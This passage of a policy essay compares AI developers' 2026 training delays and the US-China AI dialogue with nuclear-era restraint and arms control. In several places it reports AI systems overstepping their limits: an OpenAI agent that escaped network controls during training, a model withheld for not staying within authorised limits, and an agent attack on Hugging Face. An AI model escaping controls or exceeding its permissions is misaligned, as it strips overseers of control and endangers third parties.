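No comparable agreement exists between AI developers, and Anthropic has weakened its own promise. From 2023, its safety policy committed it to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

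In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that models might one day design their successors without human help. The company suggested a global mechanism for slowing development, provided that well-funded developers "in multiple countries, agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Those agreements relied on inspectors who could watch missiles being destroyed, and nobody has an equivalent way to confirm that a developer has slowed down.

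Both leading companies nevertheless held some work back on their own after that summer's incidents.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident of new safeguards |
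| 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date given |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, planned for November | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI paused training in September after an agent escaped network controls during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic described its first pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

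Anthropic's November delay differs from the others because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its weights and improve alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not ready in January. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) says the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

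Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

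None of this is a general halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his September essay and two more frontier models on 9 November.

### When restraint held

Restraint seems to have been easier when few parties had to agree, when no one feared that a rival would take advantage, when the parties had an easy alternative to what they gave up, and when each knew what the others were doing.

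| Attempt | Parties | Feared rival | Cheap alternative | Knowledge of others' conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding fission papers, 1939 | Laboratories in at least three countries | Germany | None for teams that would lose credit | Poor | Failed within about two months |
| American censorship from 1940 | Journals and scientists in one country | Germany | Publishing later | Good | Held until the government took over |
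| No hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Two states | Each other | More fission bombs | Tests only | Failed in three months |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Three states | Each other | Existing arsenals | Good for large tests | Held for nearly three years |
| Company delays, 2026 | One company at a time | Other developers and China | Selling existing models | Poor | Weeks or months so far |

Fear of a rival encourages secrecy but discourages slowing down. Once American physicists feared Germany, they were more willing to hide their results but much less willing to slow their work. The moratorium suggests that rivals who fear each other can still show restraint if each can see enough of what the other is doing and has to give up little. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and Ord warns that even the development of the atomic bomb might go differently if it happened again.

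The German programme is a hard test of these conditions. The Allies had good reasons to think they might be behind, because scientists in Germany had discovered fission, Werner Heisenberg worked there, and the country controlled Europe's main uranium mines. But by mid-1942 German officials had decided that a bomb was unlikely to affect the war, and they kept the work small. The Allies had some clues. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, studied lists of university lectures and found most German physicists teaching in their usual places. But intelligence officers did not learn how little Germany had achieved until November 1944, when an American team captured documents in Strasbourg.

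Better information might therefore have removed the original reason for hurry two years earlier, but the work might have continued anyway. Knowing that a rival is weak can make restraint possible, but it does not ensure it. When the facts did arrive, Rotblat left and nearly everyone else stayed. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the laboratory worked even harder to finish a bomb that the government could use against Japan. By then the project had a new purpose, and many of its scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

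American claims about China usually start from the opposite belief, that the United States is ahead and must stay there. Kluth points out that this gives neither side a reason to slow down, since the leader expects to win and the follower cannot risk falling further behind. The Allies could not see the programme they feared, but anyone can download the leading Chinese models and test them. Outsiders still cannot observe how good China's unreleased models are, or whether its government has a secret project.

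According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if every American developer had delayed by six weeks and no Chinese one had, the Americans would have lost 12% to 23% of that lead. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long American halt but a weak one against a short delay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, puts the lead higher than Amodei does, which would allow a longer delay.

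A company's nearest rivals are American. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker notes that Google launched four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic had applied its February condition strictly, it would have had little reason to wait while OpenAI and Google were so close, so the delay was somewhat more generous than its written policy required.

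### Warning or advertising

Critics reply that AI companies gain from describing their products as dangerously powerful, since investors may focus on the power and ignore the danger. The physicists who warned about nuclear weapons had less to gain commercially. Szilard's 1939 warning did help him get funding for his own research, but he held no shares in a company that stood to profit from the bomb.

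The blog Tech Trenches makes this case at length. Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the shares rose by about 7% that morning. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November start date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. The blog adds that every warning in 2026 came close in time to a product launch or a financing event.

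The timing proves little. Anthropic released major models on 22 September and 9 November, so every day in between was within 24 days of a launch. The rise in the share price is also ambiguous because, as the blog acknowledges, a change to stock indexes forced some funds to buy that day.

Financial sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than timing. A person who only wanted to promote AI would be unlikely to resign before his shares vested, as Coxon did, or risk most of his family's wealth, as Kokotajlo did. For a company, the equivalent is giving up revenue or a lead in a way outsiders can check. OpenAI probably did this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a month before its planned release, though the decision also avoided the liability and embarrassment of another incident. Anthropic's delay is a less clear example because its existing models kept selling.

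A statement also deserves more weight when there is a penalty for lying. Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. A false statement there could have led to lawsuits, which is why even Tech Trenches believes the company did postpone something.

Anthropic looks worst when its public statements are compared with what it asks for in private. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress, which leaked in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Six weeks later, Amodei argued in a public essay that states should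 be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Soon after the leak, Anthropic had promised to change that part of the bill, so the essay may reflect a real change of policy, but it came after criticism.

Agreement from people with nothing to sell also strengthens the case. A piece on the Council on Foreign Relations website argued that Anthropic had understated both the risks of self-improving AI and the difficulty of controlling it. METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches, METR found in November that AI capability on well-specified tasks there was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. thezvi says evaluators at the leading companies have not received the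 full access those companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Some of the warnings are probably both sincere and useful to the company, but sincere warnings can still be wrong. Szilard sincerely feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but he overestimated how close Germany was.

### Who can still stop

In early 1939 a few laboratories could have delayed a bomb by keeping quiet about their findings. By 1945 the government owned the plants, the material and the weapons, and the scientists could only send reports to officials who were free to ignore them. Franck had anticipated this, and when he joined the project he obtained a promise that he could put his views to senior officials if America was about to get the bomb before anyone else. The government kept that promise but still used the bomb.

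The heads of AI companies are closer to the position of physicists in 1939. Amodei could postpone a training run without petitioning anyone, and OpenAI could cancel the release of its own model. Each company can already slow down alone, so executives who ask the government for tools to slow down are asking for help getting their competitors to do the same. The request is reasonable, because a company that stops alone may lose its place, and Amodei notes that agreements between competitors can be legally difficult. But signing a letter about future tools is also easier than canceling a profitable model.

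On 30 November OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to promise the same. According to Tech Trenches, the statement contained no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer and country joined. A clear answer would help distinguish his fear of rivals from his belief that AI is worth building now.

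Ordinary employees have much less power individually, but they could act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, which helped bring him back. No safety demand has had support on that scale. According to one count reported by thezvi, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the evening of its launch. Signing it did not commit them to stop work.

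Executives may also find restraint harder as their companies grow. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who may accept a six-week delay more readily than a six-month one. If its safeguards are not ready in January and its rivals have moved ahead, Amodei will have to decide whether to keep his promise to wait.

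## Which differences may fade and which will last

Anthropic has to wait only because it promised to, whereas the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave American companies no choice about plutonium. Congress could remove that difference by passing a law, but a trained model would be easier to copy than a warhead under any law. Critics of the nuclear comparison often list the two kinds of difference together, but a policy meant to last ten years has to treat them separately.

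A difference is temporary if it rests on prices, institutions, knowledge or politics, since these can change while bombs and models keep their basic nature. The test has three steps:

1. Name the condition that the difference rests on.
2. Say what would change that condition.
3. Look for movement in that direction since 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

The third step matters because it is possible to imagine almost any difference fading. For example, a world government could in principle own every data centre, but nothing since 2023 suggests that this will happen. The confidence levels below are judgements, because three years is a short record and some changes have reversed.

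| Difference | What it rests on | What would change it | Movement since 2023 | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms build and control AI | Willing investors and permissive laws | A licensing law, or a crash that leaves taxpayers paying | US agencies test models but cannot compel developers | Control may fade; ownership will probably last | Medium |
| AI has few binding rules and no international inspectors | Politics | National laws, then a treaty | The EU and California require incident reports | Likely to fade for rules, less so for inspectors | Medium |
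| Outsiders cannot tell what a data centre is doing | Knowledge and access | Reliable meters, and governments that admit them | Good results in simulations | May fade at large sites | Low |
| AI's value is graded, while a bomb's is all-or-nothing | How far one developer can get ahead | A lead that rivals cannot close | Faster research, but short leads | Unclear | Low |
| There is no shared alarm | Experience and politics | A disaster, a near miss or regular contact | A US-Chinese dialogue and incident channel | Fading slowly | Medium |
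| Software is intangible | The form of a finished model | Nothing | Training sites have grown larger and easier to see | Lasts for finished models only | High |
| Copying a model costs almost nothing | The nature of information | Nothing | Open-weight models stay within months of the frontier | Lasts | High |
| AI is useful in nearly every trade | The breadth of its skills | Nothing likely | More trades use it | Lasts | High |
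| AI's value comes from constant use | What people want it for | Governments keeping models mainly as weapons | Firms have built a large business on daily use | Lasts | Medium |

Private ownership will probably last because investors fund AI willingly, but the government could still take much more control over what the owners release. A finished model is hard to find because it is software, but the data centre that trained it may be easier to find because it could draw more power than Oak Ridge did.

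### One old bomb and one old model

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other states treat the country that has it. They cite the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 on Iran, which had not yet built a bomb. They think AI is more like aircraft carriers, combustion engines or electricity, whose value depends on how well they perform.

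An old nuclear bomb keeps its value because rivals still have no missile defence that is certain to stop every warhead. A bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city. A model's value to a state depends much more on what everyone else has. If defenders use a newer model to find and fix the flaws in their software, an older model that could exploit those flaws loses most of its use as a weapon. A government that had only the best model of 2023 would have a weaker model than those anyone can now download.

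Horowitz and Kahn slightly overstate the contrast. If only the first bomb mattered, the superpowers would have had no reason to build tens of thousands more. AI may also have a threshold for terrorism. A model that could guide a small group through making a dangerous virus would still be a threat ten years later, however capable the newest models were, unless public health defences had improved. But Horowitz and Kahn are right about how today's AI affects the standing of states.

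Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, which is that superintelligence might have a binary effect if it gave its creator "a lasting first-mover advantage". This conflates having a binary effect with rewarding whoever is first, and the two were separate in nuclear history. Nuclear weapons transform the position of any state that gets them, early or late. North Korea first tested a bomb 61 years after the United States did and still gained a deterrent. But the United States gained no lasting advantage from being first, because its monopoly ended after four years. If superintelligence did give its creator a lasting advantage, AI would be more all-or-nothing than the bomb, because a state that arrived late might gain very little.

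Getting there first would not be enough to secure such an advantage. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its only rival when its models become good enough to make its research five times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old speed. The rival's research then speeds up too, and if it has as many chips and equally good methods, it covers those 30 months of progress in six months. The acceleration has made the gap in capability five times larger but left the gap in time at six months, and if progress later slows for both, the rival catches up.

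For the advantage to last, something has to stop the rival from following the same path. The rival might lack the chips, or the leader might use its six-month lead to hack the rival's data centres. The leader would also have to protect its weights, because a thief could close the gap in a day, and its own system would have to obey it. A rival with nuclear weapons would still have them, so the leader could dictate terms only if it could find or block nearly every warhead and was confident that it had. All of this would have to happen despite the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from the rival.

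The evidence since 2023 is mixed. If AI as a whole were improving at the doubled pace that METR measured inside Anthropic, a six-month lead would be worth a year of progress at the earlier rate. But no developer has stayed at the top of Epoch's index for long. If one developer were gaining a lasting advantage, the first sign would probably be a lead that grew in months, and there is little evidence of that.

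Governments may race as though AI were an all-or-nothing prize even if it is not. Trump describes AI this way when he says "whoever wins AI wins". A rival that believed him would have reason to consider sabotage, so some of the dangers of an all-or-nothing weapon could appear before anyone knew whether AI was one.

### Alarm before a disaster

The *Foreign Affairs* essay's point that AI has had no Hiroshima rests on experience and politics, so this difference is temporary by definition. The important question is whether it can end without people dying. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, predicts that deadly AI mistakes "will happen repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Liao wants governments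 to work out before such an error how an AI mistake could start or prolong a war.

Nuclear history only partly supports his prediction, because the Cuban missile crisis, a near miss, did more for cooperation than the catastrophe at Hiroshima. Hiroshima made the danger obvious to everyone, but the Baruch Plan still failed. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the missile crisis had killed very few people but badly frightened both governments.

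An AI disaster might also be much harder to interpret than Hiroshima, where it was clear who had dropped the bomb. Investigators could take months to trace an engineered outbreak, and an AI agent that has escaped its developer can look like a foreign spy. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes LaRoche, who writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. A deadly accident could therefore lead governments to accuse each other well before they agreed on a treaty.

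AI may already have had a near miss. According to an article in War on the Rocks (2026), false AI-generated intelligence nearly brought Washington and Beijing to war that spring, while American forces were operating against Iran. If so, the scare has had far less public effect than the missile crisis did.

The same article argues for confidence-building measures, voluntary steps rivals take to share information and avoid misunderstandings. These measures do not require either side to slow down or admit inspectors, which is an advantage when great powers have little interest in arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

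According to War on the Rocks, the superpowers used the 1963 hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and it eventually led to permanent risk reduction centres in both capitals in 1987. In 2013 the two governments gave the centres responsibility for cyber crises as well. Three years later President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. A narrow channel for nuclear emergencies was thus extended to a technology that barely existed in 1963. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes. But the hotline was set up after the Cuban missile crisis, so it does not show that governments will build such channels in calm times.

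### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments had some contact over AI before 2026. Both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In late 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported on 24 September 2026 that the United States and China had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade talks. Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, with the next round of the dialogue in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the dialogue would meet by November.

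It is unclear whether the officials met on time. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as due that month. There appears to be no public report that the meeting went ahead or that the governments postponed it.

The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump said that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safety measures. When asked what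 those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

The usefulness of the incident channel will depend on which incidents it covers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have counted under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's.

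Triolo also points out that each government first needs a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such national requirement, so its officials could have a working hotline but not know about an incident they should report. Commentators in China have raised similar problems. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, wants the two governments to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens when one side fails to comply. Writing in Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models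 before release.

A channel can also close when relations are worst. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that regular talks between the two armed forces on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air stopped in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, and twenty months is a long time in AI. Russia also stopped sharing information about its forces under a European confidence-building agreement in 2023, after invading Ukraine.

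Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the United States and China can currently achieve together. He says the United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Shared alarm is becoming less of a difference from the nuclear case now that both governments acknowledge the danger and have agreed to talk about it, though they have not agreed on what would count as an emergency.

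### Differences no institution can remove

A trained model is information, so copying it costs almost nothing. A government can make developers guard their weights and can imprison thieves, but it cannot make copying expensive. Inspectors can confirm that a state has dismantled a warhead because the material has to go somewhere, but even if they watch a developer delete a model, they cannot know whether anyone kept another copy.

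AI is useful in nearly every trade because the same skills serve many purposes. A model that can read, reason and write code can help both an accountant and a hacker. A regulator can ban AI from a particular job or license those who use it there, but the model remains capable of doing that job. A country can do without nuclear power, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy according to AI Frontiers, but giving up frontier AI would mean losing help with most of its economy.

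A nuclear bomb can deter an enemy from inside a silo, and no state has exploded one in war since 1945. A model does useful work only while it is running, so its owner has to put it in contact with customers, software and the internet, where people can misuse it and its mistakes can do damage. Even when Anthropic restricted Mythos, it let trusted organisations use the model. An institution could order a developer to lock a model away as armies lock away warheads, but that would sacrifice most of the model's value. A government might accept that loss for a model it wanted only as a cyberweapon, so this verdict is less certain than the other two.

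### Likenesses that may be temporary

The test can also count against the defenders. Their policies rely on a small number of frontier developers, large visible sites and scarce chips, all of which depend on prices, knowledge and politics. The nuclear equivalents have been more durable, mainly because every new bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material.

Concentration lasts as long as staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive and the extra spending keeps producing better models. If extra spending stopped improving the models, the leaders would stall while poorer developers caught up. Horowitz and Kahn mention that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, fears that the current approach, which depends on ever more compute, may not bring rapid breakthroughs. A leader could also end the concentration by publishing its best weights.

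An agreement between named companies, like the White House accord with its six signatories, would not cover newcomers. A law that applied to every model above a tested level of capability would still cover them, although officials would have many more developers to check. The US-Chinese incident channel has a similar weakness, because it covers the whole frontier only while every frontier developer is American or Chinese.

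Training sites are visible because chips work best close together and because most owners have little reason to hide the sites. Cheaper methods of training across many small sites would reduce the need to keep chips together, and fear of sabotage could give owners a reason to hide their sites. Satellite monitoring and the threat of missile strikes would then both fail, since they depend on finding the site. Whistleblowers and a register of chips would still be useful.

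The largest sites may still stay visible for many years. As algorithms and chips improve, any given capability needs a smaller data center, but leading developers keep using the savings to train better models in bigger ones. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit on frontier training long after they can no longer help enforce a permanent ban on a particular capability.

Chip scarcity depends on Chinese engineers still struggling and several governments still refusing sales. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". But he also says Chinese buyers have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can get under licence, because they are trying to build their own. If China is not buying the chips, the United States has less leverage when it threatens to withhold them.

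American officials are meanwhile tightening the controls. TechRadar reports new restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, a practice that export rules had not covered. China threatened countermeasures, and it has leverage over supplies of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's suspension of a ban on exporting both, along with antimony, to the United States was due to expire in late November.

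The controls also depend on the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes EUV machines. The Egyptian news site El Balad, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposes an American bill to tighten limits on selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China and says that export controls are a Dutch decision. A change in Dutch policy could weaken the choke point even if China makes no breakthrough.

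Policies that rely on chips will therefore work only for a limited time, though nobody knows how long. If the people close to China's EUV project are right, China could be making its own advanced chips by about 2030, before the meters that Ansari reviews are likely to be in wide use. American rules could not require those chips to include meters.

Washington could use its present advantage to seek an agreement that would outlast it. It might offer China more chips now in return for meters on both countries' future chips. But China has reason to wait if it expects to have its own supply within a few years, and in 1946 the Soviet Union turned down an offer on nuclear control made while it was behind.
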